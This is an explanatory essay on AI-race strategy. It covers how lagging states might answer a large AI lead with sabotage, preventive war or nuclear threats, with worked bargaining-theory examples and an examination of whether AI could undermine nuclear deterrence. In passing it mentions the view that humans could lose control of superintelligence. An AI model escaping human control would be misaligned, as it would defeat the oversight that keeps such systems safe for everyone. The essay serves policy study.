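# How lopsided AI advantages push adversaries toward unconventional and escalatory responses

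## What a lopsided AI advantage is, and three predictions about how rivals respond

A lopsided AI advantage is a lead in artificial intelligence so large that the state behind (the laggard) cannot match the state ahead (the leader) by ordinary competition in the time it thinks it has. A laggard in AI can still be powerful in other ways. Russia, for example, has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world but no AI company near the front. Faced with a widening gap, a laggard may accept its position, try to catch up, turn to unconventional means such as sabotage and terrorism, or escalate to a more violent or dangerous level of conflict. Strategists disagree about how far a lead in AI pushes states towards unconventional or escalatory responses, and the answer bears on whether any state should try to build such a lead.

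### What people mean by a lead

Most discussion of who is ahead in AI concerns models, the trained systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. In December 2026 the strongest public models were American, but the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by scoring models on one index and finding when a public proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

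Ninety-three days is only a rough estimate of the gap between the two countries. Raschka notes that American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models private. Government testers have found larger gaps. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

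Hacking, the ability with the most direct military use, shows a similar spread. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). American and British testers also had the Chinese model Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

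The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), writing with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, nonetheless concluded that nobody can now assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The committees point to a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026, an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The gap is still five months, but it protects the leader less than it used to, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

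A lead can also shrink in months while the difference in ability stays the same, if each month brings more progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind and at least four, fewer than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now". On these figures, the American lead over China in late 2026 was between three and eight months. Other rivals were much further behind. Anthropic calls China the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories chasing the frontier, so Russia, Iran and North Korea can copy or download models but have little prospect of overtaking anyone.

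A state can have the best models and an army that barely uses them, so a lead in AI-equipped forces should be considered separately from a lead in models. In the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy, the US Secretary of War ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to field the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. China may be competing harder on use than on models. Kyle Chan, an analyst, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI throughout the economy and are not aiming at human-level general AI. Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster, and reports that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

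AI is harder to measure than planes and missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead and go to war, each expecting to win.

The lead that strategists fear most does not exist yet. It would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, or from superintelligence, which is AI far beyond them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning. Once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, progress speeds up because better AI builds better AI, and whoever reaches that point first, even by a little, pulls away from everyone else. The leader then uses these systems for weapons, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks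 that disable an opponent's forces and defences that stop its missiles. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let it get its way against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of such a lead. In "subnuclear dominance", the leader can subdue its adversaries with cyberweapons or drones, but their nuclear deterrents still work. In a "strategic monopoly", the leader also removes their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. It might do so by tracking their submarines or shooting down their missiles.

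Many experts doubt that any of this will happen. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of it alone might make states quick to use force in a crisis.

That fear can turn a gap of a few months into a lopsided advantage. A company 93 days behind in an ordinary industry can still compete, but a government that is 93 days behind and expects its rival to cross the threshold within 60 days has no time to catch up and has to act on that guess.

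### The case for a single leader

A unipolar AI strategy is a plan for one state or bloc to reach the most powerful AI first and keep the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for one in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. His model is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because AI scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. If progress were fast enough, a lead of months might be enough. He also thinks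 nuclear weapons would not protect the losing side, because better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones could destroy them.

He also wants the lead for the sake of safety. A leader two months ahead would have to rush through the most dangerous phase of development, whereas a leader two years ahead could use six months of that lead to make its systems trustworthy. He has little faith in treaties, because in a close race each side would gain too much by breaking out of them. He would rather bargain from strength. Once an American victory was clearly coming, Washington would promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and China would accept limits on dangerous technology. One reason he gives for the offer, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, is to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. The most prominent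 advocate of a unipolar strategy therefore expects that it could provoke an attack, and is counting on China to accept the deal first.

Anthropic makes a more cautious version of the argument. It wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by tightening controls on chip exports. It expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line, and argues that a close race would press companies to release models without proper testing. Anthropic sells the models whose lead it wants to protect, so its forecasts warrant some skepticism, though its argument about testing can be judged on its merits.

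The US government's language has been blunter than its plans. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a necessity. An executive order of December 2025 aimed to sustain America's "global AI dominance", as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*. In September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote. Much of this "dominance" is industrial policy; the December order, for instance, was about overriding state AI laws. The War Department's strategy, with its "race to maintain Military AI Dominance", comes closer to a unipolar aim. Planners in Beijing have to decide how literally to take this language, and caution would push them to take it literally.

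Whether a unipolar strategy makes sense depends on what one expects of AI, and Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Aschenbrenner holds the dominance doctrine, which is the view that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will overwhelm the rest. Proponents of the extinction doctrine expect similarly rapid progress but think people will lose control of superintelligence, so the state that wins the race will lose along with everyone else. Proponents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without giving any state a weapon that beats all others. Many experts hedge between the three.

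A laggard's reasons to act also depend on which doctrine its leaders believe. If they believe in dominance, they have a motive to stop the front-runner from winning. If they believe in extinction, they have a motive to stop anyone from finishing, even if the front-runner offers safety assurances. If they believe in replacement, they have little to fear beyond lost markets and ordinary military disadvantage.

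### What a laggard can do

The mildest response is to accept second place and seek good terms. A laggard can also catch up by copying, as Chinese developers have done. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, US investigators found that some of them used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them. Espionage goes further, and Aschenbrenner feared above all that China would steal a finished model and use it to start its own run of self-improvement.

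Sabotage is covert or deniable damage to a rival's capability, by cyber, human or physical means, short of open war. Against an AI leader it might mean quietly corrupting a training run or cutting the power to a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A lagging rival that wants more distance from an attack can arm a proxy, a group that fights on its behalf, or support terrorism against the leader's civilians.

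Nuclear threats are the next step up. A laggard that used one to demand the shutdown of an existing AI programme would be attempting compellence, which aims to change what an opponent is already doing, rather than deterrence, which aims to stop it from starting something. The gravest step is open attack on the leader's armed forces or its data centres, which came under fire in 2026. The order is approximate, since a terrorist attack may kill thousands and a nuclear threat may hurt nobody.

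A state that attacks first may be acting preventively or preemptively. It launches a preventive attack to stop a future shift in power, when no enemy attack is imminent. In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad to keep Iraq from one day building a bomb. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, although historians still dispute whether Egypt meant to attack. A strike on an AI leader to forestall superintelligence would be preventive, while a strike by a lagging state that thought its nuclear forces were about to be attacked would be preemptive.

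### Three predictions

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that AI superiority provokes rivals. They write that even the pursuit of a decisive breakthrough could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes". The underlying problem is what theorists of war call a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to honour it. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China has this weakness, since nothing would hold Washington to its promise of non-interference once the United States had superintelligence.

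The precedents that Hendrycks and colleagues give fit the AI case less well than they appear to. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and in both cases the stronger side was considering a strike on a weaker, rising rival, whereas an AI laggard would have to strike a stronger one.

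If superiority does provoke rivals, their drastic acts should cluster while the lead is growing but not yet secure, and should target its sources, such as laboratories, chip supplies and data centres. Records of the rivals' deliberations should show their leaders worrying about lost time. Both the drastic acts and the worry should be less common among states level with the leading one.

The opposite prediction, that superiority discourages challenges, is close to official American doctrine. *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, the Department of the Air Force's April 2026 announcement, cites the goal of "reestablishing deterrence through technological superiority". Aschenbrenner expects a beaten China to negotiate, and Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety go best when the American lead is large. On this view, challenges should become rarer as the gap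 widens, states that are behind should make concessions, and the worst crises should arise between near-equals.

Another possibility is that AI changes little, because outmatched parties would use sabotage, terrorism and nuclear threats anyway. Weak states and armed groups relied on such means long before modern AI. In that case, how often these means are used should depend on the political dispute and the overall military balance, and should not jump when the AI gap widens. Attackers would hit data centres for the same reasons they hit refineries and airports.

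A long list of weak parties that resorted to sabotage or terrorism cannot show that superiority provokes rivals, because the same list could exist even if AI changed little. Testing for provocation requires comparing the same rivals before and after the gap widened. Discouragement is even harder to detect, since governments that decide against an attack seldom leave a public record of it. The two effects can also occur together. A leader strong enough to rule out open attack may push its rival towards covert sabotage, so a fall in open attacks can hide a rise in sabotage.

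## Bargaining theory: when striking early beats waiting

A laggard that attacks to stop a leader's breakthrough starts a war that will probably hurt both sides. Since the 1990s, political scientists have worked out exact conditions under which a coming shift in power makes such an attack rational anyway. Even if the leader is far ahead, the laggard must also expect to lose a lot more ground quickly and be able to prevent that loss without unbearable harm to itself.

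### Why war needs explaining

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) started from the fact that wars are costly and risky. Suppose two states dispute something worth 10 to either of them, each would win a war with probability 0.5, and fighting would cost each of them 2. War would then leave each side with 3 on average and destroy 4. Any peaceful division that gives each side between 3 and 7 is better for both. Because war is costly, such a range exists whatever the odds of victory. Greed and hostility therefore cannot explain war by themselves, since two greedy, hostile governments would still do better to split the stake peacefully.

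Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might fail to reach the bargain. One is private information. Each side knows its own strength and has a motive to exaggerate or hide it. Military AI may make this worse, because a state that demonstrated its best cyberweapon to prove its strength would help its rival defend against it. The other is the commitment problem, which also undermines Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China.

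In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argued that scholars had relied too heavily on private information to explain war, and put more weight on commitment problems. Private information explains long wars poorly, since after years of fighting both armies know a good deal about each other's strength, and it gives an odd reading of some historical cases.

### The promise a rising state cannot make

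In an AI race, the leader is the rising state and expects to be far stronger after its breakthrough. As Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out, both states would prefer a binding guarantee to a costly war, and the declining state may attack only because it cannot get one.

Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several seemingly different situations, including preventive war and, when striking first brings a big advantage, preemptive war. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain his argument, a state with a first-strike advantage must either strike or let the advantage pass to its opponent, and holding back has the same effect as a sudden loss of power.

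The same problem arises when states bargain over something that will itself shift the balance of power, because a state that concedes now will have less to bargain with later. Advanced chips are an example, since they determine who can train the strongest models. Taiwan makes a large share of them, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

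### A worked example

Suppose a leader and a laggard dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever holds it, such as control of a sea lane. Both value each year's benefits at 0.9 of the previous year's, so holding it forever is worth 10. The laggard would have a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, but it expects the leader to make an AI breakthrough within a year that will cut that chance to 0.1. The winner of a war keeps the stake permanently, and fighting imposes a one-time loss of K on the laggard.

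If the laggard fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − K, or 5 − K.

If it waits, the most that the leader can hand over this year is the entire stake, worth 1. Next year a war would be worth only 0.1 × 10 − K, or 1 − K, to the laggard, and the leader will have no reason to offer more than that. If 1 − K is negative, the laggard will not fight and the leader need not offer anything. Waiting is therefore worth at most

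1 + 0.9 × max(0, 1 − K),

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets. Once K is 1 or more, this comes to 1, and the laggard does better to fight if 5 − K is greater than 1. War pays whenever K is below 4.

If K = 2 and war would also reduce the leader's payoff by 2, fighting gives each side 3. If the leader promised the laggard 0.4 of the stake every year, the laggard would get 4 and the leader 6, so both would do better than by fighting. But next year, fighting would give the laggard only 1 − 2 = −1, so the leader could break its promise. The laggard foresees this and attacks now.

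The answer changes a good deal with the numbers. The same sum, for other starting points and other expectations, gives these results:

| The state's chance of winning a war | War pays if K is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 now, 0.1 next year | 4 |
| 0.5 now, 0.45 next year | never pays |
| 0.5 now, falling by 0.05 a year until it reaches 0.1 | never pays |
| 0.5 now, with a 50% risk that it is 0.1 next year | 3.2 |
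| 0.5 now, with a 10% risk that it is 0.1 next year | never pays |
| 0.9 now, 0.5 next year | 8 |
| 0.2 now, zero next year | 1 |
| 0.1 now and always | never pays |

If the laggard's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.45, war is never justified, because the leader can make up the loss out of this year's stake. Starting from even odds, the laggard's chance has to drop below about 0.44 within a single year before an attack makes sense, even if fighting destroys nothing. The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. A laggard that slides from 0.5 to 0.1 over eight years loses just as much in the end as one that drops suddenly, but the leader can compensate it for each small step as it comes. An AI lead that takes a decade to spread through armies resembles the slow slide, while one that comes from AI improving itself within months resembles the sudden drop.

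The last row matters most for whether superiority provokes rivals. A laggard that is weak and expects to stay equally weak has nothing to gain from a preventive war, because the bargain already reflects its weakness. In this theory, a lopsided advantage provokes preventive attack only while the laggard expects that advantage to grow.

### Strong and weak attackers

The laggard's present strength also matters. Robert Schub's *Unfair Fights* (2017) ties preventive conflict over young nuclear programmes to how unequal the two states already are, and the table helps explain why. A dominant state that expects to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 will fight at any cost below 8. A weak state that expects to fall from 0.2 to nothing will fight only if the cost is below 1, because it has little to lose. War is also likely to cost the dominant state less. Preventive war is therefore much more likely from a rival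 that is strong now but expects AI to cancel its strength than from a state that is far behind in AI and everything else.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave a reason to expect trouble from weak states even when no shift in power is coming. In his paradox of power (1991), the poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into fighting. Each side in his model divides its resources between producing and fighting, and the fighting decides how they split the joint product. In the simplest version, both sides spend the same amount on fighting because an extra unit gains each side the same amount. If the richer side has 100 and the poorer side 50, each spends 37.5, which is three-eighths of the richer side's resources and three-quarters of the poorer side's.

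Hirshleifer's argument holds only while the poorer side has enough resources to match the richer side's spending on conflict, which in the simplest version means up to a resource ratio of three to one. It also weakens as fighting becomes more decisive, meaning that a small edge in effort wins a much larger share. Military AI of the kind Aschenbrenner imagines would make fighting extremely decisive. The argument therefore fits a modest AI lead better than an overwhelming one. It also addresses only how much a weak state spends on conflict, and gives no reason to expect the money to go to terrorism rather than tanks.

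### Attacking on a guess

In the base case the laggard is certain that the breakthrough is coming. Suppose it thinks there is only a 50% chance. If the breakthrough fails, the laggard keeps its even odds, and with them the 5 − K that it could get by fighting. Waiting is then worth up to

1 + 0.9 × [0.5 × max(0, 1 − K) + 0.5 × max(0, 5 − K)],

and war pays only if K is below about 3.2. Once the laggard puts the chance of a breakthrough under about 14%, war would not pay even if it were free.

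If a laggard goes to war at even odds and its estimate is right, the attack will be a mistake half of the time. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro built a theory of preventive war around such mistakes in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They pointed out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme, rather than happening on their own, as economic growth does. If rivals could see every such investment, the threat of preventive war would deter it and peace would hold. But a state that can hide its programme may hope to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. The rivals know this, so they may act on inconclusive evidence and attack a state that is not arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

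AI companies can train models in private, which makes their investment hard for rivals to see. But the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy judges in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that American security is probably too weak to stop China from following technical developments inside US projects. If so, weak security would make a mistaken attack less likely, though it would also make theft easier. Visibility would not necessarily deter the leader from going ahead. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, visibility deters investment because the threat of war is believable, and a threat to start a war with a nuclear-armed leader may not be.

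### Fear of destruction, and cheap sabotage

So far the laggard has risked only its share of a stake, but some governments might fear that a dominant AI power would destroy them. Suppose the laggard counts its own destruction as a loss of 10, and the leader would destroy it after either a breakthrough or a victory in a war now. Waiting is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 10, or −8. Fighting now brings even odds of winning 10 or losing 10, so it is worth −K. The laggard fights if K is below 8, twice the earlier limit.

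If a war between the United States and China went nuclear, K would be far above 8. Nuclear retaliation is the main reason the cost of a preventive war might stay prohibitive. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) includes a debate over whether AGI would change the nuclear balance.

Sabotage costs much less. Suppose that a covert operation has an 80% chance of stopping the breakthrough for good and costs the laggard 0.2, which might stand for a one-in-twenty risk of a reprisal that costs it 4. Go back to the laggard that fears only for its share of the stake. If the operation works, the laggard keeps its even odds and the 5 − K that goes with them. For K between 1 and 5, sabotage is worth up to

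1 − 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × (5 − K).

With the option of sabotage, the laggard goes to war if K is below about 2.1, sabotages if K is between about 2.1 and 4.7, and waits if K is higher. Without that option, it goes to war at any K below 4. Sabotage therefore makes open war rarer but widens the range of K in which the laggard takes hostile action.

Fear of destruction greatly widens that range. A laggard that expects to be destroyed would accept a loss of up to 7.2 for the same 80% chance of stopping the breakthrough, even if nuclear weapons rule out open war. So a nuclear deterrent that prevents invasion leaves most of the motive for sabotage.

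This example overstates the appeal of sabotage, because a damaged data centre can be running again within months. A laggard that only delays the breakthrough must bear the losses again with each attempt, and every new attempt adds to the risk of discovery. The figure of 0.2 also assumes that the leader can tell an attempt to slow its AI from the start of a war.

### What RAND's analysts expect

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask what would make force tempting and arrive at four variables:

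- the character of the expected shift, including its size and speed;
- the effectiveness of the available ways to prevent it;
- their costs;
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as war or as extortionate demands once it is stronger.

In the worked example, these are the fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the 80% chance that sabotage works, the cost K, and the fear of destruction.

The danger of preventive attack is lower when AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a laggard that sees time to catch up need not feel locked into permanent weakness. Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 430* that AI would be good for stability if it behaves like a fairly normal technology, but would make preventive attack more likely if it improves itself and changes the military balance very quickly. Burdette and Demelash also see making attacks less effective as a practical remedy.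 If AGI depends on huge computing sites, a state can spread, harden and duplicate them, so that no small set of targets is worth a war.

After working through three scenarios, they judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They argue that leaders would "roll the iron dice" only if they held four beliefs at once: that the shift in power was decisive and irreversible, that the enemy was bent on destroying them, that force could stop the shift, and that using it would not set off the general war they already feared. If a government had a 30% chance of holding each belief, and the beliefs were independent, it would hold all four less than 1% of the time. The true figure should be higher because the beliefs are probably not independent. A government frightened enough to think its enemy is bent on destroying it will find the other three easier to believe.

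Burdette and Demelash also conclude that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. This fits the arithmetic of strong and weak attackers, because a state that alone has AGI resembles the one that is about to fall from 0.9 to 0.5. It has much to lose, and its new weapons may let it attack with little harm to itself. It also knows from experience what AGI can do, whereas a laggard has to guess. Hendrycks and colleagues rate the danger of preventive conflict much higher than Burdette and Demelash do. They disagree partly about K, and in particular about whether a laggard could disable an AI project without starting a war.

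Rendall and colleagues share the doubts about open war, finding it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they point out that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war rather than tolerate Soviet missiles nearby. They think a government might take such a risk again if it could see that its rival's leading AI systems were already improving themselves at a runaway pace.

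### Beliefs count as much as capabilities

The laggard has to estimate every number in its calculation. It will not start a war if it puts the chance of a breakthrough below 14%, even if the breakthrough is in fact certain, but it may start one if it wrongly believes a breakthrough is coming. RAND (2020) made a similar point about nuclear weapons after a series of workshops with AI and nuclear specialists, concluding that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think AI can do as on what it can do.

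Burdette and Demelash find the risk highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly and for good. Clark thinks this puts government advisers in an awkward position. Persuading leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful may also persuade them that a rival's programme is worth attacking, but staying quiet will leave them unprepared for AGI.

At present, disbelief in superintelligence probably lowers the risk of preventive war. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as nobody has seen it, and count this complacency as a reason to doubt that preventive war will happen. According to IAPS, influential people in China doubt more often than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Because China watches American AI closely, its leaders' beliefs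 will track the truth, though imperfectly. A sceptical government could do nothing during the years when it had the most time to react, then suddenly change its mind when only drastic options were left.

### Two games about the AGI race

The preventive-war models begin with one side ahead. Two other RAND studies examine why states race at all. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a careful pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive a payoff of A. The other adopts the technology later and receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to x, below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c because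 of the added danger of accidents, misuse or war.

A country facing a careful rival can raise its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x by accelerating. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the payoff for being first and B the payoff for being second, but the added danger lowers its payoff by c. If the gain is greater than c, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 2.4, so a danger that lowers each country's payoff by 1 will not deter either.

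If c is 3, mutual care becomes stable, because neither country wants to be the first to speed up. Mutual acceleration is also stable, which is more worrying. Once one country accelerates, both face the danger anyway, so the other has no reason to hold back. The technology's danger is therefore not enough to guarantee caution. Each country also needs to be confident that its rival is being careful, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification.

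They then let the race run over many rounds, with a probability p in each round that AGI does not arrive. Until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns on their AI: C each if both are careful, and F for a country that accelerates alone. Mutual care holds if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With the numbers above and c at 1, the term in square brackets equals 1.4. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, being careful has to earn a company only about 0.16 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, being careful has to earn 1.4 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI comes nearer. It may be hard even early on, since a company that neglects safety to ship sooner will often earn more in the meantime.

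Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the two countries, the United States and China, a more hostile option: sabotage. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both do. Root then adds AGI-based "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes dangers that build up for everybody, such as misuse or loss of control over AI.

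The two studies agree that a large enough shared danger can make restraint rational. They disagree about repetition, which can support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' analysis but makes matters worse in Root's. Although both analyses come from the same organisation, they can differ because the result depends on the payoffs the modeller chooses. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their answer could change if some of their assumptions did not hold, including identical payoffs for both countries, full information and a shared view of the risks.

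The game assumes identical countries, which is especially awkward here because no country in it is ahead. It can explain why a state tries to catch up, but not what an outmatched state does instead. Root's version is closer to the question and easier to check. If sabotage is the best policy in a single round, before any wonder weapon exists, the United States and China should already be sabotaging each other's AI programmes.

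### What the models leave out

Nobody knows K, x, or the laggard's chance of winning a war after a breakthrough that has not happened. Small changes in these numbers can change whether war makes sense, as the difference between 0.44 and 0.45 showed. The models can rank situations by danger, but predicting war between two particular states would require figures that neither state has.

Even with good figures, the theory could not predict whether a particular pair of states would fight. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two pairs of states can face the same commitment problem, and one pair will fight while the other finds a way out. Explaining one particular war is then like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Finding states that stayed at peace through a large shift in power would therefore not refute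 the theory, and finding one preventive war would not confirm it.

In these models, a state is also a single rational actor. In a real lagging state, the air force may think it can destroy the data centres, the finance ministry may want the leading state's chips, and the head of government may expect to lose office, or worse, after a humiliation. Waiting can then be worse for the head of government than for the country.

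Leventoğlu and Slantchev identified another gap in the standard theory. It explains why a declining state attacks, but not how fighting solves that state's problem unless the other side is destroyed. The question does not arise in the worked example, where the winner keeps the stake forever, but it would arise immediately in an AI war. If a laggard destroyed the leader's data centres, the leader would still have engineers who know how to train the models, the money to rebuild and a new reason to hurry. Unless the laggard could occupy the country or keep bombing it, it would face the same choice again in a few years, against an enemy that had stopped offering compensation.

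## Nuclear deterrence: what an outmatched nuclear state does to keep its ability to retaliate

A nuclear-armed state that trails in AI can protect itself without attacking the leader's AI programme. If it can be sure of retaliating, much of the leader's new strength is useless against it. Outmatched nuclear states have worked to preserve their ability to retaliate since the 1950s, and their record is the best available guide to how such a state would respond to an AI lead.

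### Why a poor state can hold off a rich one

North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and 7% as many as the United States. Fearon points out in his chapter for Perry World House and RAND that before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea now has about 60 warheads, as Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026), and no country invades it. The far larger US arsenal has not made the Kim family stop building weapons.

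The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1966 that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its enemy's army. It keeps that power only while it has a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate after a nuclear attack, so governments put great effort into hiding, moving and hardening their weapons. Britain relies on submarines alone. The United States spreads its weapons among silos, bombers and submarines, and Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks.

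Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side can win even if it cares less about the prize. He compares a clash between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends at least as much on who cares more as on who is stronger. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made the same point about Russia on the 80,000 Hours podcast, noting that the American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's but Washington has little leverage over anything Moscow cares about enough.

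In the auction model, a state can protect only what it values highly. Fearon accepts that a leading state with AI-improved weapons might take marginal territory from a nuclear rival that valued it less.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear state?

Fearon argues that AGI could make conflict between nuclear states depend on strength again, rather than on willingness to take risks, only if it let its owner either destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of those launched. He doubts that it could do either.

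A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target, so even a superintelligent planner would lack the data to estimate the chances of success. The target state could also deploy decoys or move its weapons at random. Fearon mentions a suggestion to keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

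He thinks a near-perfect defence is even less likely. An attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably and surround them with decoys. If missiles no longer worked, it could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Cyberattacks on command networks might delay retaliation but probably wouldn't prevent it permanently, and states can isolate those networks more thoroughly than they do now.

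*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest opposing case. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that cost rather than physics has kept disarming strikes out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. But most of the cost of aerospace equipment is office work such as design, testing and compliance. If AI did that work, the leading state might pay $100,000 for an interceptor while the lagging state still paid $1 million for a missile.

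Pimpale expects costs to fall by the mid-2030s, after which the leader could afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would look for submarines' faint wakes and for trucks carrying missiles, laser satellites would detect submarines down to 200 metres, and underwater drones would follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors would be stationed in orbit. More accurate missiles would permit much smaller warheads, and Pimpale estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make it easier to order.

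Pimpale doubts that AI could hack launch systems outright, but thinks it could confuse or delay the warnings that a quick launch depends on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that autonomous weapons might very quickly knock out command posts and even nuclear weapons.

Some of these methods are unreliable. Radar detects submarine wakes only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. Winter-Levy points out that seawater blocks most of the signals used to find things on land, and that a navy can fool listening devices by playing recordings of its submarines. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so failing to find even one could be fatal for the attacker.

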